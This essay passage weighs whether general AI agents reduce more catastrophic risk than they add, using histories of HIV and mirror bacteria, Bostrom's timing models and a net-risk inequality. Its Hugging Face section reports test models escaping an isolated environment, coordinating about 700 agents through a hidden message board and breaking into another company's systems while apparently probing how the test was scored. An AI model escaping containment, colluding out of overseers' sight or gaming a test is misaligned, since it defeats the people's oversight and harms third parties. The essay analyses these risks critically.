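In the mid-1990s, researchers estimated that a patient's body makes 10 billion new viruses a day. If each has a 1 in 30,000 chance of carrying a particular mutation, and that mutation defeats a drug, more than 300,000 resistant viruses appear every day. If resisting three drugs takes three different mutations, the chance that one virus has all three is 1 in 27 trillion. A fully resistant virus would then appear about once every seven years, and treatment makes it rarer still by cutting the number of new viruses.

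Doctors began treating HIV with combinations of three drugs in 1996, and American AIDS deaths fell by more than 40% the following year. Doctors already treated tuberculosis with drug combinations, so a good theorist might have recommended them for HIV from the start. But AZT was the only approved HIV drug until 1991, so there was nothing to combine it with. Chemists had to invent the other drugs and test them on patients.

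Most of the world then waited much longer for the treatment than it had taken to invent. In 2000 it cost over $10,000 per patient a year, far more than poor countries could pay. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a generic version for $350 a year. AIDS deaths worldwide kept rising until 2004, eight years after an effective treatment existed, and it took until about 2016 for half of those living with HIV to receive it. The obstacles in that period were high prices, patents, too few clinics and a lack of political will.

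In this history, the failure to make an HIV vaccine best supports the argument for a more powerful intelligence. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Capable, well-funded scientists have still not made one that works well. HIV mutates constantly, and it hides by inserting its genes into the patient's cells. The immune system almost never clears the infection, so researchers also have no natural recovery to copy. Only one large trial has shown any protection, about 31% in Thailand in 2009, and a later trial of a similar vaccine in South Africa found none.

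People may be too weak in this case as well as too slow. But an AI's designs would still have needed testing, and the trial in Thailand lasted about six years and involved more than 16,000 volunteers.

People eventually found a way to prevent HIV infection without a vaccine. An injection given every two months became available in 2021, and in June 2025 US regulators approved lenacapavir, which is injected only twice a year. In its trial among young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it caught HIV. The American list price was about $28,000 a year, but in September 2025 two Indian companies agreed to sell generic versions for about $40 a year from 2027. The number of infections it prevents will depend on production and funding.

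The main obstacle changed as the AIDS epidemic went on. For decades it was noticing the disease, in the 1980s it was understanding it and then developing tools against it, and after 1996 it was drug production and political will. A faster general intelligence could have helped people notice the disease, understand it and develop the tools, and it might still help with a vaccine. It could have done much less about production and political will, which together delayed treatment for most patients by more than the 15 years between the first reports of the disease and the combination drugs.

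### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are different because they do not exist. If someone made them, they might evade much of the immune system and resist the viruses that normally kill bacteria. They might therefore spread through people, animals, plants and soil with little to stop them.

Until recently, the scientists closest to the idea of mirror cells saw no danger in it. Mirror cells were one of the proposals at a 2018 workshop that the US National Science Foundation held to choose new goals for synthetic biology. John Glass, who was there, recalls 80 or 90 experts in the room and says "not one of us thought this was a bad idea" (DeMarco, 2025, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*). The foundation later funded some of the work.

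In December 2024 Glass and more than 30 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, with a technical report of about 300 pages. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms without compelling evidence that they would be safe. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* notes that several of the scientists had once hoped to help create mirror life before changing their minds. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* says that the group drew largely on existing experiments and established biology. Much of the evidence therefore already existed in 2018, but it was spread across immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and nobody had put it together.

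They estimated that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, while DeMarco gives a range of 10 to 30 years and a cost of about half a billion dollars. The danger is also uncertain, and nobody can settle the question by experiment without making the bacteria. Asimov Press observes that the words "may" and "possible" appear hundreds of times in the report. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British scientific advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make ordinary cells harder to infect.

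The policy response began in earnest in 2026, when a scientific advisory board to the UN Secretary-General warned of potentially catastrophic consequences. The research organisation RAND then proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, there may be few early warning signs, and defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Prevention is the opposite of what Wildavsky advised, which was to prefer recovery when people cannot predict a hazard well, but recovery may not be possible here. Prevention also requires unusually little sacrifice, since nobody has mirror life yet. Scientists can still make individual mirror molecules, some of which could become useful drugs.

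In July 2026 the US government published a policy that bars federal funding for several kinds of high-risk biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026) reports in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that a footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms. The policy was due to take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026).

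This is only a partial countermeasure. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that restrictions on privately funded research would need a new law from Congress, and that no government had yet passed a law against mirror life. Scientists disagreed about whether a ban was justified so early. Some also feared that the wider policy's vague wording would obstruct useful research on ordinary diseases such as tuberculosis.

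The first bottleneck was noticing the problem, and from now on it is likely to be political will. General AI would have had its best chance to help in this case. A system that had read the literature of all three fields might have seen the problem in 2018, when a room full of experts missed it, and it would only have had to write a memo.

Even a good adviser helps only if somebody asks it what could go wrong. A funding agency could ensure that somebody asks by requiring outside experts, or an AI, to criticise every ambitious proposal before it awards a grant. This would bring much the same benefit as an agent that looks for dangers on its own initiative. And people did find the danger without AI, apparently with years to spare.

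### What held up each response

People who believe that defence needs general AI can make a strong case from these histories. In three of them (1918, HIV before 1981 and mirror bacteria in 2018), people failed for years or decades to notice or understand something that a better mind might have grasped from the available evidence. People also had time to recover from their mistakes in all six cases, and they might not with a faster or deadlier hazard.

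The opposing argument is that people repeatedly failed to use good solutions. Cities lifted their restrictions after a few weeks, governments took 13 years to limit CFCs, blood banks rejected a test, and most people with HIV waited about 20 years for drugs that already worked. Where more intelligence would have helped, it could nearly always have come as advice, and none of the six cases clearly required a machine with the power to act.

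The second case fits the evidence better for hazards that unfold over months or years. None of the six hazards did its damage within hours, so this history gives neither side much evidence about hazards that fast.

| Hazard | Noticed | Explained | First working countermeasure | Wide use | Main bottleneck | Would a faster general intelligence have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | 1918 | 1933 | Distancing, 1918 (partial); vaccine, 1940s | Distancing, October 1918 | Understanding and tools | Little during the pandemic, perhaps a lot afterwards |
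| Ozone hole | 1984–85 | 1986–87 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | Political will | Perhaps by years, if it had predicted the cloud chemistry |
| HIV/AIDS | 1981 | 1983–84 | Blood test, 1985; combination therapy, 1996 | Treatment for half of patients by about 2016 | Tools, then production and political will | Yes with drugs and perhaps a vaccine, little with access |
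| Mirror bacteria | By December 2024 | In theory, 2024 | US funding ban, 2026 (partial) | Not yet | Noticing, then political will | Yes, as a critic in 2018 |
| COVID-19 | December 2019 | January 2020 | Test, January 2020; vaccine, December 2020 | 2021 in rich countries, later elsewhere | Testing and production of vaccines | By days in design, perhaps by weeks elsewhere |
| XZ Utils backdoor | March 2024 | March 2024 | Return to an older version, March 2024 | Within days | Noticing | Yes, by investigating small oddities |

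## Do general AI agents create more unforeseen hazards than they remove?

A machine that can work out how to stop an unfamiliar danger could also cause one. So step 5 requires general AI agents to remove more danger than they add, not just to stop some hazards that people with narrow tools would miss.

### The case for building superintelligence soon

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that superintelligence could reduce or eliminate other existential risks, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism. He defined superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, which is much more than step 5 requires.

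Bostrom's argument depends on whether superintelligence or nanotechnology comes first. He thought that people would probably build superintelligence sooner or later, so they would have to face its risks in any case. If it came first, it might protect them from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology came first, they would face the risks of both in turn. He concluded that people should build superintelligence as soon as possible, but "with great care".

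Suppose superintelligence has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and nanotechnology has a 5% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology completely, the total risk is 20%. If nanotechnology comes first, the total risk is 5% + 95% × 20%, or 24%. But this assumes that superintelligence is just as dangerous whenever people build it. If they use the extra years to get its risk below about 16%, waiting is safer. We can't work out how long to wait from the order alone.

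Bostrom later named the two kinds of danger state risks and step risks. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that a state risk comes from remaining in a situation, so it grows with time. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. State risks are a reason to hurry, but the right time to take a risky step depends on whether people can make it safer by waiting.

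Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, mentions a simple model by Binder that puts the two together. Let h be the yearly risk from everything else and r the risk of the step to superintelligence. If people wait T years, their chance of coming through safely is

e^(−hT) × (1 − r)

If safety research reduces r at a steady rate k, the best time to build is when r has fallen to h/(h + k). Ord's estimates for hazards other than AI add up to about 9% a century, or 0.09% a year. With his 20% chance of losing control of a machine more intelligent than humanity, that gives the following waits:

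| Yearly cut in the step risk | Best wait | Step risk when people build |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | None | 20% |
| 2% | About 76 years | 4.3% |
| 10% | About 30 years | 0.8% |
| 50% | About 7 years | 0.1% |

Building superintelligence immediately is best only if safety research cuts the risk by less than about 0.4% a year, because waiting then achieves almost nothing. In the model, a successful superintelligence removes every other existential risk, an assumption that favours building one.

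Bostrom's 2026 paper is far more favourable to haste. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. Without superintelligence, he says, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

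(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 97%. In most of Bostrom's examples where people can choose the date, the best delay is less than ten years. He often recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the system itself.

The 97% comes mostly from curing ageing and has very little to do with defence against hazards. In another of Bostrom's cases, life expectancy rises only to 60 years, and the acceptable risk drops to 33%. If superintelligence had no effect on ageing and removed only Ord's 0.09% annual risk, the same method would give an acceptable risk of about 3.6%.

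*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also counts only the interests of people alive now. In a preface, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse which timing would minimise existential risk, but set this aside for future work that "might never get done". In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Even for readers who don't share his reaction, the 97% doesn't answer step 5, which is about protecting civilisation.

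These calculations also treat superintelligence as a single step, after which the danger is over. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also includes a state risk from AI, because the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions. Slowing development therefore adds months of exposure to existing models, and even a complete pause leaves them running.

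This matters a great deal for a machine meant to provide permanent protection. If it had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the risk would add up to 9.5% over a century, about as much as all the non-AI hazards in Ord's list combined.

Gan also shows how much the timing of safety research could matter. In one scenario, a laboratory that develops AI at full speed has a 75% chance of causing an irreversible loss of human control. If it first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the original development path up to a year late, the risk can fall to 8%. Both figures depend on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on an assumption about how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The scenario is useful mainly for showing that a delay of a few months could be worthwhile even when a rival is close behind.

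### The net-risk inequality

We can write the condition for step 5 as an inequality. Let B be the risk this century from hazards other than AI if nobody improves the world's defences. People with narrow tools would remove a share n of it, and people with general agents would remove a share g. If the agents add a risk A of their own, they lower the total only when

(g − n) × B > A

Supporters of general AI often leave out n and so credit general agents with all the risk they remove, including risk that an air filter or a retooled laboratory test would have removed anyway. Critics can make the opposite mistake by treating narrow AI as safe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* points out that a model with powerful biological abilities could help an expert develop a new bioweapon without being general. A should therefore include only the risk that general agents add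 beyond the risk from narrow AI.

On Ord's figures, B is about 9% and A is about 20% if somebody builds the machine. The agents fail the test even if they remove every other existential risk and narrow tools remove none. They also fail it with his overall AI estimate of 10%. Someone who thinks AI is much safer gets a different answer:

| Risk the agents add (A) | Extra share of other risk they must remove (g − n) |
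|---|---|
| 20% | More than all of it |
| 10% | More than all of it |
| 5% | 56% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

*Don't worry about superintelligence* takes the more relaxed view, arguing that a disaster from unfriendly superintelligence is very improbable and that fear of one should not delay the benefits of AI. If "very improbable" means 1%, agents that removed an extra 11% of other risk would be worth having, and a reduction of that size is quite plausible.

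Many researchers would choose a higher figure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15% as the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence. It cites surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys show that the worry is common in the field, but not that the number is right, because nobody has experience of superintelligence to base it on.

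The risk from AI therefore decides the answer for anyone who puts it above 9%. Below that, the answer depends on g − n, which nobody has measured either. Past surprises suggest that g − n is small for hazards that unfold over months or years, but it could be larger for fast ones. If B were three times Ord's estimate, which is within his margin of error, agents that added a 20% risk would pass the test if they removed an extra 74% of the other risk.

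An agent also has to be better than a general adviser, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, which leaves action to people. Suppose an adviser would remove 60% of the other risk and an agent would remove 70%. On Ord's figures, the agent's power to act would then prevent only 0.9 percentage points of risk. If that power adds more risk than it prevents, people should keep the adviser.

### The attack on Hugging Face

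In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the isolation and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A powerful unreleased research model did most of this, and the models were running with reduced safeguards.

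OpenAI asked METR and another independent organisation, Redwood Research, to investigate, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says their 91-page analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. METR reported that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

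The agents showed no sign of trying to do harm. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking for answers that would help them pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. METR later concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be finding out how the test was scored. Under either explanation, they attacked another company in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

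This hazard seems to have been only partly unforeseen. People had described the general danger long before. Bostrom warned in 2003 that even a superintelligence on an isolated computer might get out by persuading its handlers to release it. But hundreds of agents organising an attack through their own message board appears to have been a new form of that danger.

OpenAI had some warning, however. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in the company's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed, and failed to act on, several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. To that extent the attack was less like the Boxing Day tsunami than like Hurricane Katrina, where warnings also went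 unheeded.

Hugging Face cut off at least part of the attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI's staff investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved. They learned that it already had, and only then realised that their own agents were responsible. Revoking a credential is a very narrow defence, and it works whether the intruder is a person or 700 AI agents.

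OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. That may be true, but it is much easier to show that a guardrail catches an attack once the attack is known. OpenAI's planned fixes include tighter network controls, better alerts and monitoring of the models' written reasoning. Most of these are ordinary security measures that don't require a general agent.

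We cannot estimate the size of A from this incident, because the damage was nowhere near catastrophic and a company would presumably deploy a defensive agent with its safeguards on. But OpenAI was testing much the same abilities that a general cyber defender would need, and it concluded that the failure was as much about alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) as about security. Better containment would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, and a defensive agent has to work outside containment.

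### When the hazard is itself a general AI

Step 5 seems strongest when the danger is a hostile general AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is associated with the 2022 claim that only a comparable AI could stop one. Such an attacker could invent new methods faster than people could understand the old ones. Bostrom adds that it could copy itself easily and that the move from roughly human ability to superintelligence might take days, leaving very little time to retool.

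LeCun has argued that if a general AI turned dangerous, people could build a second AI solely to stop it, and that the specialised AI would win if both had the same computing power. A small chess program can beat a far larger general model at chess, which supports his argument.

But chess has fixed rules, and a general attacker can change its method. If a specialist defender keeps it out of a computer network, it may bribe an employee or rent computers elsewhere. The defender's designers would have had to foresee those moves, and narrow recognisers have the same weakness. LeCun's claim is therefore most convincing when the attacker has only one route.

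Defenders can partly solve this by concentrating on the chips, electricity and access to other machines that any AI needs, whatever its plan. Defenders who can cut these off don't have to be cleverer than the attacker, just as Hugging Face did not have to outthink 700 agents to revoke a credential. This works only while the attacker depends on equipment that the defenders can find and control. Once the attacker has copies on computers all over the world, turning off the right ones becomes much harder, and a defender with general intelligence might be the only one able to keep up.

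An AI comparable to the one it guards against could be unreliable, though. If a system has a 10% chance of being hostile and its guard has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that both go wrong is 1%. But if the same training produced the same flaw in both, the chance is 10%. More than half of the 1,200 OpenAI agents joined in the July attack, so it would be rash to assume that one agent will restrain another of the same kind.

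This case for step 5 is also somewhat circular, because a general AI is needed to stop a hostile one only if somebody has built general AI in the first place. The argument works only if somebody else is going to build it anyway, as Bostrom assumed in 2003.

That assumption may be wrong. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two rival states' choice between racing and pausing as a game. If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, pausing is a state's best response out of self-interest. In other cases, both states would rather pause together than race, but each fears that the other will carry on alone. A way to verify that the rival has paused would then do more good than a defensive AI. Without one, each state may reasonably want its own general AI for protection, even though both would be safer if neither had it.

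### Is destruction cheaper than defence?

The economist Tyler Cowen, who expects humanity to last only about 700 more years, has a broader reason to doubt that better problem-solving will keep people safe. When Patel suggested that creative societies would invent protections faster than their enemies could invent weapons, Cowen replied that destroying things costs much less than building them. He asked what would happen when a new bomb cost $60,000, and worried about mistakes like those of the Cold War.

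If 700 years is an average lifetime under a constant risk, the risk is about 13% a century, not far below Ord's 1 in 6. The price of a weapon determines how many people can try to use one. Suppose each group that can afford a devastating weapon has a 0.1% chance of using it successfully in a given year. With 10 such groups, the yearly risk is about 1%. If the price falls and 1,000 groups can afford one, the yearly risk is about 63%. To bring it back to 1%, defenders would have to make each group a hundred times less likely to succeed.

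Deutsch answered that people have become safer throughout the history of civilisation. Plagues once killed a third of the population or more, and a ten-kilometre asteroid would have wiped out early humans, whereas now it "will just mean higher taxation". He also doubted that people could end civilisation today even if they tried. They could cause enormous suffering, but some people would survive and resolve never to let it happen again.

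He is probably right about natural hazards in general, but too optimistic about the asteroid. In 2022 NASA changed the orbit of an asteroid about 160 metres across, but a ten-kilometre one would have roughly 250,000 times the mass. His historical evidence is weaker against Cowen, who is worried about weapons that don't exist yet. The survivors' good intentions wouldn't help much either if the weapon stayed cheap, because a single group could ignore them and use it.

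Deutsch gave a better reply using Bostrom's image of inventions as balls drawn from a jar, in which a single black ball would destroy civilization. He conceded that the next ball could be black, but said that every white ball people draw reduces the number of black ones left. For example, a germ that would destroy a society without vaccines may be manageable for one that has them. But some inventions also add black balls. Cheap DNA synthesis helps people make vaccines, but it also lets more laboratories make dangerous viruses.

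General AI agents would help both sides, so the outcome depends on which side is more limited by a shortage of good ideas. Defenders may benefit more in software, because they can search their own code before releasing it, and a single repair protects every computer that installs it. Biology looks worse for them, because an attacker needs only one pathogen that works, while defenders need clinical trials, factories and the cooperation of millions of people. If agents made design almost instant for everyone, the attacker would have little left to do, but most of the defenders' 343 days would remain.
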